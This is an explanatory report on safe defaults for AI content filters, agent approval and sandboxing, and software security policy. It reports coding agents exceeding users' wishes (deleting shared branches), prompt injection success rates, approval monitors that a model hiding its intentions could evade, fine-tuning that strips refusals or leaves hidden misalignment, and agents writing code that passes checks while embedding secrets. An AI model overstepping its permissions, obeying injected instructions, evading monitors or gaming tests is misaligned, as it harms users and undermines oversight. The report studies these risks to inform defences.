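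Two OpenAI customers have complained about checks they couldn't predict. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one reported that a model had failed even though an earlier one, trained on the same dataset with the same seed and settings, had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, the other couldn't find out why the service had rejected a file they considered clean. Two complaints don't show how often the checks are wrong, but they do show why an automatic test should tell the customer which examples caused the failure.

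Google Cloud leaves more to the customer. Its guide, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, lists automatic evaluation after training as an optional preview feature, which Google Cloud charges for separately. The guide doesn't mention a compulsory safety test, though the company may run one without describing it there.

OpenAI's check will soon cover few new models. The company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will end self-serve fine-tuning for the remaining ones on 6 January 2027. Eight days later, it plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with customers' fine-tuned versions. Customers who move to an open model and a library such as TRL will have to arrange their own safety tests.

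## Which safety features of model services and agent frameworks are on from the start?

Most developers never fine-tune a model. Their programs send text to a model on a provider's machines and pass the reply to a user. The provider can add filters to supplement the refusals that the model learned in post-training. Microsoft and Google offer similar filters but have made opposite choices about whether to turn them on by default.

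### Azure filters from the start, Google does not

If a developer builds the homework helper with an OpenAI model on Azure and changes no settings, Azure checks every prompt and reply for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A classifier rates the text safe, low, medium or high in each category, and Azure blocks anything rated medium or above. Microsoft's example of low-level hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid", so a pupil could type that and still get an answer. Azure also looks for prompts written to make the model break its rules, and for replies that reproduce protected text or code. If Azure blocks something, the program gets an error that names the category.

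On Google's Gemini API, the equivalent filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. These adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the rules. Google's *Safety settings* attributes the default to "the model's inherent safety" and says the model's default behaviour covers most uses. Developers cannot turn off some other protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these cover. Google also blocks replies that might expose sensitive personal data, such as account numbers.

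Leaving a filter off avoids false alarms and delay. Microsoft's definitions put historical references to the Holocaust under medium violence even when the text doesn't endorse it, although they also count educational and historical contexts as safe. The filter could therefore block ordinary questions about twentieth-century history in a homework helper. Elhanafy (2025) asked on a Microsoft forum for help with an agent meant to detect self-harm, which had to read the kind of message the filter screens for. Setting the filter to its lowest level of blocking didn't make the agent reliable. Microsoft estimates that each guardrail check takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking both prompt and reply could add as much as 200 milliseconds.

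The case for Azure's choice is that a model's training sometimes fails. Google itself warns that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them, and a separate filter might catch some of these. Google's argument is weakest for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals it relies on. Neither company's guides report how much harmful text its filters catch or how many harmless messages they block, so it is hard to say which default is better overall.

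Google's default setting, `OFF`, also returns no ratings of harmful text. Another setting, `BLOCK_NONE`, blocks nothing but returns a rating for each category, so a program can count how often harmful text appears. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, `BLOCK_NONE` isn't available to all Google Cloud users, so some developers can't get the ratings without also blocking replies. TRL's users similarly lost the measure of drift when the KL penalty went to zero.

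### Settings that are easy to get backwards

Developers who adjust these filters depend on the documentation, and some of it is wrong. In its mid-2026 overview of guardrails, Microsoft explains that the "Low" setting flags content of low severity and above, and that "High" flags only the most severe content. It then labels "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, which is backwards. A developer who wanted strict filtering and trusted the label would choose the weakest filter. Microsoft's older guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, describes the order correctly.

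Google Cloud's page has a similar mistake. It gives `OFF` as the default for recent models, but a list further down marks medium blocking as the default. Someone who read only that list would think a filter was running.

An Azure agent uses the guardrail of its underlying model until the developer gives it one of its own, which replaces the model's guardrail completely. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence filter, but the agent's own guardrail checks for violence only in users' messages and final answers, so Azure doesn't check the agent's tool use for violence at all. A developer who writes a guardrail to add one check therefore has to copy over all the others to keep them.

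### When the developer has to supply the filter

Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, offers guardrails but applies none by default. The developer must create a guardrail, choose its filters and refer to it when calling the model, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. AWS charges for each filter in use. If the developer writes a second program and forgets to refer to the guardrail, that program gets unfiltered answers even though it uses the same account.

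Since April 2026, a company's administrators have been able to remove that risk by applying one guardrail to every call from every account in the organisation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) states that if a developer's own guardrail sets a different rule for the same thing, the stricter rule applies. Administrators still have to switch this on and create the guardrail separately in each region where the company uses Bedrock.

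OpenAI publishes a guardrail library that developers can install and configure themselves. It replaces the usual program for calling a model with one that also runs the developer's chosen checks. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check can't run, the program by default carries on and reports that the check found no violation. This can happen when the developer mistypes the name of the model that performs the check. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", and developers have to choose "Fail-Secure Mode" if they want an error instead. The names match those of electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default refuses access.

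AWS warns that the same kind of typing mistake, a malformed guardrail name in the organisation-wide policy, makes every Bedrock call in the organisation fail. That could shut down a company's products for an afternoon, but somebody would find the error that day. With OpenAI's default, by contrast, the homework helper would keep running without its guardrail, possibly for months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, come with a filter only if the host adds one. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a filter for models from Azure's catalogue that run on one of its pay-per-use endpoints, set to medium for text by default. The customer can switch it off without approval, and Microsoft warns that it doesn't run with every programming interface. A school that runs the same model on its own computer gets only the refusals trained into the model.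 It could use OpenAI's library, which also works with local models, but somebody would have to know about it and set it up.

### Two coding agents

Agents are models that act through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. A filter for hateful text does little to stop an agent from deleting a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

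The two main protections against this are approval and isolation. With approval, the agent must get permission before it takes a risky action. With isolation, it works in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network connections it can reach. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have different defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A classifier decides (since August 2026, on individual and team plans) | The user decides, or a second agent if the user chooses Auto-review |
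| Isolation | Off until the user enables it | On, with no network access and edits only in permitted folders |
| How to turn protection off | Choose the mode that bypasses permission checks | Choose Full Access mode |

The Codex entries describe its settings in spring 2026. If a user enables Claude Code's sandbox but it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A rule that forbids a particular tool still applies in Claude Code's bypass mode.

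Developers who build their own agents have more to decide. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer requires a person's approval for one tool, which cancels a customer's order. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a request that no rule covers goes to a function that the developer writes. The kit also has a mode that denies such requests instead.

### People stop reading the requests

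Claude Code's earlier, stricter default asked the user before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. People found this tiring, and many turned the questions off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any program.

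OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority allowed every command that began with the word "python". They describe other users who switched to Full Access mode or approved commands they didn't understand.

Users who still saw Claude Code's approval requests approved 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. In OpenAI's illustrative sample, an automatic reviewer approved 713 out of 720. Because a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, Anthropic ran an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.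 Their attention also seemed to fade, as about 17% rejected the command early in a session but only about 5% did after fifty or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. The decline over time may also be partly because testers who approved quickly were more likely to reach fifty requests. But even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

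These figures cover two companies' coding agents. Microsoft, Google and AWS don't say in their guides how many customers keep, loosen or remove content filters. Wiz found unprotected MCP servers in hundreds of cloud environments, but that count doesn't show what share of servers were protected.

### A model takes over the approvals

Both companies responded in 2026 by letting a model approve most actions. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March and made it the default for individual and team plans in August, but Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit those in the project without a check, and sends riskier actions to a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's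 explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. People caught only six that it missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have blocked 89.6% and missed 110.

Those commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous. Of 52 real cases in which Claude Code went beyond what an employee wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30%. In most of the missed cases, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, and when it does block one, Claude Code can often find another way to do the task. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request, and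 still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The new default gave up a strict rule that many people avoided for a looser one that they might keep. Whether that helps depends partly on the users who had stopped reviewing anything. Imagine reviewers so careful that they catch 95% of dangerous actions, and suppose a quarter of sessions skip review altogether. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly, manual approval catches about 71% of them:

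0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71

A classifier that misses 17% would catch 83% if every session used it, but only 62% if the same quarter of sessions stayed in bypass mode. That is less than the careful reviewers caught, though in both cases the classifier would catch more than people as inattentive as the testers. Anthropic didn't change the setting for users who had set a different default, and its figures on bypass mode come from before the default changed, so they don't show how many of those users moved to the classifier.

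Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction, but users chose their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no decision. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends the rest to a second agent. That agent rejected seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of them, so a person had to step in three times instead of 720. By then, Auto-review accounted for more than half of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens.

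According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user who disagrees with a rejection can approve that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer checks it again. This override is much narrower than PyTorch's `weights_only=False`.

Unlike a sandbox, which enforces an exact boundary, a reviewing model can misjudge. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantee and wouldn't reliably stop a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

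One test of these agents is relevant to Google's claim that a safe model needs no extra filter. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Without extra safeguards, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, and none did in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% succeeded with Full Access and 5.8% with Auto-review. An additional check therefore made almost no difference for Anthropic's models but reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's model by more than two-thirds. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and prompt injection is a different problem from hateful or dangerous text. Still, the result suggests that a provider should test each model before deciding it needs no filter.

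### How hard is each protection to refuse?

Defaults also differ in how easily people can turn them off. Refusing a default is "free" if the developer can change a setting without involving anyone else, and "logged" if the developer can still refuse but someone else can see it. Refusal can also require approval or be impossible. In the table, "demand" means what the developer or user must do to benefit from the protection.

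| Protection | At the start | Demand | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's four harm filters | On, at medium | Tune if medium doesn't suit | Approved by Microsoft |
| Azure's check for attempts to bypass the rules | On | None | Free |
| Gemini's adjustable filters | Off | Switch on and tune | Free |
| Gemini's core protections | On | None | Impossible |
| Bedrock guardrail | Absent | Switch on, tune, remember in each program | Free, unless an administrator enforces it |
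| OpenAI's guardrail library | Absent | Switch on, tune, remember to choose the strict error mode | Free |
| Filter on a self-hosted model | Absent | Supply, tune and maintain | Free |
| Claude Code's classifier | On for most plans | Remember to review high-stakes changes | Free |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Off | Switch on | Free, unless an administrator enforces it |
| Codex's sandbox | On | None for ordinary work | Free |

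The protections that customers cannot turn off cover harms such as child exploitation, where hardly any customer has a legitimate reason for an exception. It is harder to make protections against violence and hate mandatory because novelists, historians and moderators have reasons to work with such material.

None of these services logs refusals as its main safeguard, though companies can add this themselves. Elastic's ready-made monitoring rule, *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User*, runs every ten minutes and raises an alert when someone repeatedly calls Bedrock without a guardrail. Logging would suit many of the free entries in the table because it lets a colleague notice a developer who forgot, without delaying one who has a good reason.

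Requiring approval to turn off a safety feature works only if customers can request that approval. Any Azure customer can raise or lower the threshold on the four harm filters, but only Microsoft can allow a customer to turn them off. In late 2025, Microsoft accepted such requests only from "managed customers" and was not taking on new managed customers. Everyone else, including a developer like Elhanafy with an unusual but legitimate task, had no practical way to get approval.

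An employer can often judge such a case better than the provider because it knows what the work requires. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, users can turn off the harmful-content filter for a conversation if their administrator has allowed it, for example to summarise offensive material as part of their job. Azure administrators can also set minimum guardrails for all of a company's models. However, a developer working alone has no administrator and depends on the provider's choices.

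## Who pays for safe defaults, and what makes vendors ship them?

A company that switches a protection on for all its customers has to run it, repair what it breaks and answer the complaints. If the company leaves the protection off and a customer is broken into, the customer bears most of the loss. In its April 2023 guidance, CISA tried to persuade software makers to take on this burden. Britain and the European Union have used law to shift it, and Google once used its control of the most popular web browser.

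### What the vendor saves

Suppose a company sells accounting software to 1,000 firms. Each firm has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that costs it $1 million, and a second login check would halve that chance. Turning the check on for everyone would save the customers, on average,

1,000 × 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5 million a year

It would also cost the vendor, say, $50,000 in support calls. The vendor benefits only if break-ins cost it something too, through lost business or lawsuits. If it bears a share s of its customers' losses, switching the check on pays when

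s × $5,000,000 > $50,000

so s has to be above 1%. A vendor that bears half a percent saves $25,000 a year by leaving the check off, although the check is worth a hundred times its cost. It can do better still by selling the check as an extra. If 100 firms pay $1,000 each, the vendor takes in $100,000 and the other 900 firms stay exposed.

Customers can rarely tell which software is safer, so they have little reason to pay more for it. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that liability matters more to security than technology does, using cash machines as his example. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security.

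Zabierek and Lord (2026), who used to run CISA's Secure by Design campaign, make the same complaint about software in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, writing that incentives "reward speed to market over customer safety".

Vendors often charge extra for two protections, single sign-on and detailed logs. Single sign-on lets employees reach every service through one company login, so when someone leaves, the company can shut them out by closing a single account. Many vendors include it only in their most expensive plans. Logs record who did what, and a customer without them may never learn of a break-in.

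In 2023, Microsoft yielded to pressure to include more security logs in its standard licence. That spring, a hacking group based in China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations. The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June by monitoring a log of opened messages. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, so victims on the standard licence could not check it. In July, about a week after the intrusion became public, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get these logs free and that it would keep their records for 180 days instead of 90.

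Better logs would have helped more victims notice the breach, but would not have kept the attackers out. The circumstances were also unusual. Few vendors bear as much of the blame for a customer's breach as Microsoft did, because the attackers had used its own key. The victims also included senior American officials, and CISA was pressing for the change.

### A pledge without penalties

CISA and its partners revised their guidance in October 2023 to explain more clearly how companies could follow it. The guidance was still voluntary, but Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that people saw it as a step towards making vendors liable for flaws in their products. In the accounting example, liability would raise s.

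In May 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge to work towards seven goals within a year. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* lists them:

1. Get more customers to use a second login check.
2. Reduce the use of default passwords.
3. Reduce one or more whole classes of vulnerability.
4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws.
6. Publish fuller and faster records of vulnerabilities.
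7. Give customers better evidence of intrusions.

CISA's pledge covers business software, and signatories choose how to meet each goal. CISA states that products should include multi-factor authentication, logging and single sign-on at no extra cost. But the goals list free logs and single sign-on only as examples of what a company might do, so a vendor could meet all seven goals and still charge extra for single sign-on.

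The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA does not enforce it or verify that companies keep it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's original version contained firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back because they feared the agency was in effect regulating software.

### What the signatories did

Six months into CISA's secure-by-design pledge, 248 companies had signed. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, told The Record in *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that there were "maybe 15 or so" reports of concrete, measurable progress. That is about 6% of the signatories, although none had reached the one-year deadline. Cable thought the results had exceeded expectations, but Bugcrowd, a signatory that sells programmes for reporting flaws, warned that the pledge could become a "checkbox exercise".

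CISA didn't want to be both organiser and judge, so it planned to have a civil-society group review the signatories' progress. No such review seems to have appeared. CISA also decided not to remove companies that did nothing, reasoning that customers would notice the missing reports.

Most of the available evidence comes from companies describing their own work. Sophos, a security company, reported in 2025 that it had stopped accepting login codes sent by text message, and that passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device, accounted for over 20% of logins to its main product. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to an announcement that Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, would block password-only logins by November 2025.

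Snowflake might have made the change without the pledge, because in 2024 thieves with stolen passwords had broken into the accounts of many of its customers who had no second login check, and the publicity was terrible. Microsoft might also have acted without the pledge, since it was recovering from the email theft when it signed. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) cites Microsoft's report that its security programme had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That work covered far more than defaults, but it gives some idea of how much labour a large vendor can save by postponing security.

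The programme then lost its leaders. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek resigned in April 2025. Mondaq reports that in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a separate rule requiring federal agencies to collect forms in which software suppliers attested to secure development. This removed one of the few ways the government had used its buying power to back the campaign.

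The pledge itself survived, and Bright Defense counted 367 signatories in July 2026. CISA still argues that software makers should prevent whole classes of flaws. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes an August review in which 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belonged to types that had ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Zorz adds that too many vendors have moved too slowly. The catalogue includes old products and companies that never signed, so it can't show whether signatories did better than others.

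CISA's priorities may be shifting, though. Coker (2026) reports in *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* that the agency's new four-year strategy puts rapid detection and response ahead of "passive defense". The agency is still recovering from large staff cuts, as Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*. Zabierek and Lord launched their institute in November 2026 to continue the work from outside government. They plan to measure the state of software security, which the pledge never did consistently.

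### Laws that set the default

Britain made one safe default compulsory on 29 April 2024. Arnold & Porter's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2024) explains that makers, importers and distributors of connected consumer products, such as cameras and smart speakers, may no longer sell them with common or easily guessed default passwords. Each device must have its own password or let the buyer set one. Makers must also give buyers information about security updates. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

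The rule against shared default passwords is easy to enforce. An inspector can buy two cameras and check whether their passwords match, and almost nobody has a good reason to want a shared one.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Products must reach the market "with a secure by default configuration" (quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025), unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Automatic security updates must be on by default where applicable, with an easy way to opt out. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to The Stack's *EU "GDPR-level" Cyber Resilience Act comes into force*.

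The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. According to the European Commission's timeline, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents since 11 September 2026. The requirement for a secure default configuration applies from 11 December 2027, so its effect is not yet known.

*SoK* (2024), a review of the literature on secure defaults, found that policymakers had widely adopted the idea, but there were few empirical studies of it. A law has to describe the safe setting in words a court can apply. A ban on shared passwords is precise, but a requirement that products be "secure by default" leaves each manufacturer to assess its own risks and regulators to decide whether the assessment was reasonable.

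### One browser changes everyone's cookies

Google changed a default for much of the web in 2020, although no law required it. When someone logs in to a bank's website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every request to identify the user. Browsers used to send the cookie even when another website had triggered the request. A malicious page could therefore contain a hidden form requesting a money transfer, and the visitor's browser would submit it to the bank with the bank's cookie attached. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

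Website owners could prevent much of this by adding a `SameSite` label to their cookies. Chrome had supported the label since 2016, but few sites used it. In February 2020, Google began treating every unlabelled cookie as `SameSite=Lax`. With that label, the browser sends the cookie when a user follows an ordinary link to the bank, but not when another site submits a form to the bank.

Some sites need their cookies to work inside other sites' pages, for example to process a payment. They had to opt out of the default one cookie at a time, by adding `SameSite=None` and using an encrypted connection.

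Google started with a small share of users. In April it reversed the change to avoid breaking essential services early in the pandemic, then resumed the rollout in July. It also made a temporary exception for cookies less than two minutes old, because some login systems relied on receiving them with a form sent from another site.

Google wrote the new code, but website owners paid for most of the repairs. They couldn't realistically refuse, because well over half of their visitors used Chrome. A company in this position can act faster than a legislature and can reverse a mistake within days. But site owners had no vote, and they had to trust Google not to favour its own business when deciding what was safe for the web.

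### Who could do this for alignment tools?

Hugging Face is probably the closest equivalent to Chrome, because other training tools build on its TRL library and it hosts more than two million models. It already used this position when it made safetensors its default format. It could also show on each fine-tuned model's page whether anyone had rerun the original model's safety tests on the new version. But if it ran those tests itself, it would have to pay for computing on models that mostly earn it nothing.

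TRL's maintainers have little to gain from a safer default. If they turned drift measurement back on by default, many users would immediately notice the extra memory use or running time. But if a hospital's model quietly lost its refusals, the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients, and hardly anyone would trace it to a library setting. In the accounting example, this corresponds to an s close to zero. TRL is also free, so its maintainers have no customers who might pay more for a safer version.

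Fine-tuning services have more at stake, because the customer's model runs on their machines and news reports would name them if the model did something terrible. This may be why OpenAI and Microsoft test customers' models before deployment while TRL has no such test. Cloud providers also charge extra for some protections, such as AWS's guardrail filters and Google Cloud's evaluation after tuning. These fees are easier to justify than a surcharge for single sign-on, since each check uses computing time, but they also give customers with small budgets a reason to go without.

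A laboratory that trains its own models with private tools pays for safe defaults and gets much of the benefit, because a misaligned model damages its own product. It therefore has the best commercial reason to develop them, but less reason to turn them into a polished library for other people. Outsiders also can't see which protections its engineers leave on.

Regulators have so far concentrated on whoever made the original model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of that model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters would use a tiny fraction of that, so it normally wouldn't take on those duties. The original maker would have run its safety tests before the hospital changed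 the model.

### What the official guidance covers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published joint guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023, with the support of agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines take the same approach to defaults as CISA's general guidance. They also recommend that developers test a system's security before releasing it, but explicitly exclude safety and fairness tests from their scope.

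In January 2025, the British government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles for the cybersecurity of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification (TS 104 223) on it later that year, and then a European standard (EN 304 223). The code is less direct about default settings, but some provisions come close to the subject. Under one of them, developers should manage the risk from functions that a system has but doesn't need.

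The code also counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, and it treats a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. A company that followed the code would have a reason to retest its model after fine-tuning.

On training, these documents mainly cover protection from attackers, who might poison the data or tamper with the finished model. None of them recommends a KL penalty, mixing in safety data or any other way to preserve a model's refusals when the data are clean and there is no attacker. The Cyber Resilience Act has the same limit, because its requirements concern cybersecurity. A post-training library could satisfy all of those requirements while its default settings produced a less safe model.

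To fill this gap, a regulator would first have to decide what to require. Britain could ban shared passwords because people agreed on the safe alternative. The experiments on emergent misalignment haven't produced a defence that suits every kind of training, and a law that required a specific defence could force developers to keep using it after researchers found something better. Requiring developers to test the finished model and publish the result would be easier to justify at present.

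### Small developers and researchers

Compulsory defaults can cost small developers proportionally much more than large ones. *CYBERFORT* (2026) describes a platform that helps small firms comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. In its first completed case, for a security-monitoring product, the platform linked 32 company policies to the requirements, but 15 objectives were still not covered. A large vendor can give such work to a compliance department, but in a six-person firm it probably takes programmers away from fixing flaws.

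The EU responded to this objection with exemptions. The Act leaves out free software that its makers don't supply commercially. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. The OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, has published resources to help developers comply. Britain's AI code also exempts academics who build systems only for research and don't deploy them.

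These exemptions protect volunteers, but they also cover much of the software whose defaults other products inherit. A free post-training library may fall largely outside the Act even if thousands of commercial products depend on it. The companies that sell those products remain responsible for them, and many won't have checked the library's settings.

Safety tests raise a similar problem of scale. A 12-minute safety test would add a quarter to the running time of a 48-minute fine-tuning job, the average in Kaczér and colleagues' estimate, but almost nothing to a week-long training run. A shorter test would help the student with one graphics card, but short tests can give unreliable results.

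The objection is weaker against a default that people can turn off with one explicit line. A small developer without a safety specialist gains the most from a library with sensible default settings, because it would otherwise have to learn what a large laboratory's staff know or go without. The library could require a test result only when somebody tries to deploy the model, so researchers who never deploy it wouldn't have to run the test.

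## Where does the comparison with software security fail?

A security engineer would recognise the design of a library that tests each model before deployment and lets developers skip the test with one explicit line of code, but would be less familiar with the fault it tests for. People write ordinary programs line by line, whereas a model's behaviour comes from training that nobody fully understands, so some of the conditions that made safe defaults work for software may be missing.

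### Nobody can write the check

Rust's compiler can rule out most memory errors because they have an exact definition. For a buffer of n bytes, a write to position i is safe if 0 ≤ i < n, whatever the program is for. Nobody has a similar condition for an aligned answer. The same paragraph about drug doses can be right for a nurse and dangerous for someone in despair. People can also send a model more messages than anyone could list.

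elspood had worked in attacking and defending computer systems since 2000 when he or she wrote *Security Mindset* (2022). It argues that real assurance requires formal proofs even for ordinary software, and that the halting problem makes such proofs unattainable. The halting problem is the theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. Alignment researchers would also have to formalise problems that nobody has thought of yet.

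Compilers such as Rust's get around the theorem by rejecting every program that breaks their rules, including some that would have run safely. Programmers accept this because they can write most useful code within the rules. But nobody can currently prove that a model is aligned, so an equally strict alignment checker would reject every model.

Developers therefore rely on tests, which support weaker conclusions. If a model answers n randomly chosen questions without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 good answers the limit is 0.1%, so a model that handles a million messages a day could still answer 1,000 of them harmfully. Even this limit holds only if users' messages resemble the test questions. A test that never mentioned fishing would have missed the model that misbehaved only when users mentioned it.

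But most security defaults don't prove anything either. The Windows firewall didn't fix the programming error that Blaster exploited, and break-ins at Google fell only by half after it switched on two-step verification. elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of error impossible, and found ones that scaled for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. Still, without an exact check, a default can't do for misalignment what Rust did for Android's memory errors. It makes more sense to judge an alignment default as we would a second login check, by how much it reduces the rate of harm and by its drawbacks.

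### A good setting can expire

One firewall setting suited nearly every home computer for years, but in post-training the right setting depends on the task and may change with the next model. For example, a KL penalty that prevented misalignment also stopped a model from learning new meanings for arithmetic symbols.

Protection can also wear off during later training. In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents reduced alignment failures by training models further, but Anthropic didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

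New uses also cause problems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) lists the pace of change among the main difficulties for people who deploy open models, because safety tools soon fall out of date. In its example, clinics began using speech-to-text software to write up consultations, and the software invented racial remarks and treatments in some of the records. A filter built to block harmful requests to a chatbot would probably not have checked for such errors.

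Permissions for agents raise the same problem. A coding agent is safest if it can reach only the folders its task requires, but those folders may change with every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that overly strict permissions can make an agent less useful, and calls it an open problem to guarantee that an agent has only the access it needs.

Security settings also become outdated, as the encryption mode CBC did. When a library sets the mode inside a function, its maintainers can change it. A post-training library could similarly look up values tested for a given model and training method. But its maintainers would have to repeat the tests for each new model family, and an outdated value would produce no error message.

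This is a serious practical limit, and it affects fixed numbers more than fixed procedures. A rule requiring the service to test every model after training doesn't need a new value for each model, although somebody has to keep the test questions current.

### Misplaced confidence

A developer who has read that a library is safe by default may skip precautions they might take if they knew it had no protections. Users of PyTorch's safe mode were in this position until someone found its flaws.

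Alignment adds the danger that a partial repair can hide the fault from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of good conversations. Only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were then misaligned, and its score on a test of truthfulness was not meaningfully lower than the original model's. But when a system prompt mentioned coding, the model still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model, so a service can't rely on checking the data beforehand either.

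*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar gap in ordinary software. AI agents wrote code that passed the researchers' checks but did not fulfill the security purpose of the task. In ten cases, the agent put a secret, such as a password or signing key, directly into the code, often beside otherwise correct login logic, where a reviewer could easily miss it.

However, developers are often overconfident even without a default to rely on, as some were in the Python encryption experiment. A default is worthwhile if it reduces harm by more than the precautions developers skip because of it would have.

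Suppose 10% of fine-tuning jobs produce a misaligned model, half of developers test for this, and the test catches 80% of the bad models. The share of jobs that put a misaligned model into use is then

0.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 6%

If a default defence halves the rate of misalignment and every developer stops testing, the share is 5%, which is still an improvement. If the defence prevents only 30% of cases, the share rises to 7%, which is worse than having no default. With these numbers, the defence must prevent more than 40% of cases to make up for the lost testing. If developers keep testing, the defence that halves the rate brings the share down to 3%, provided that the remaining cases are no harder to detect.

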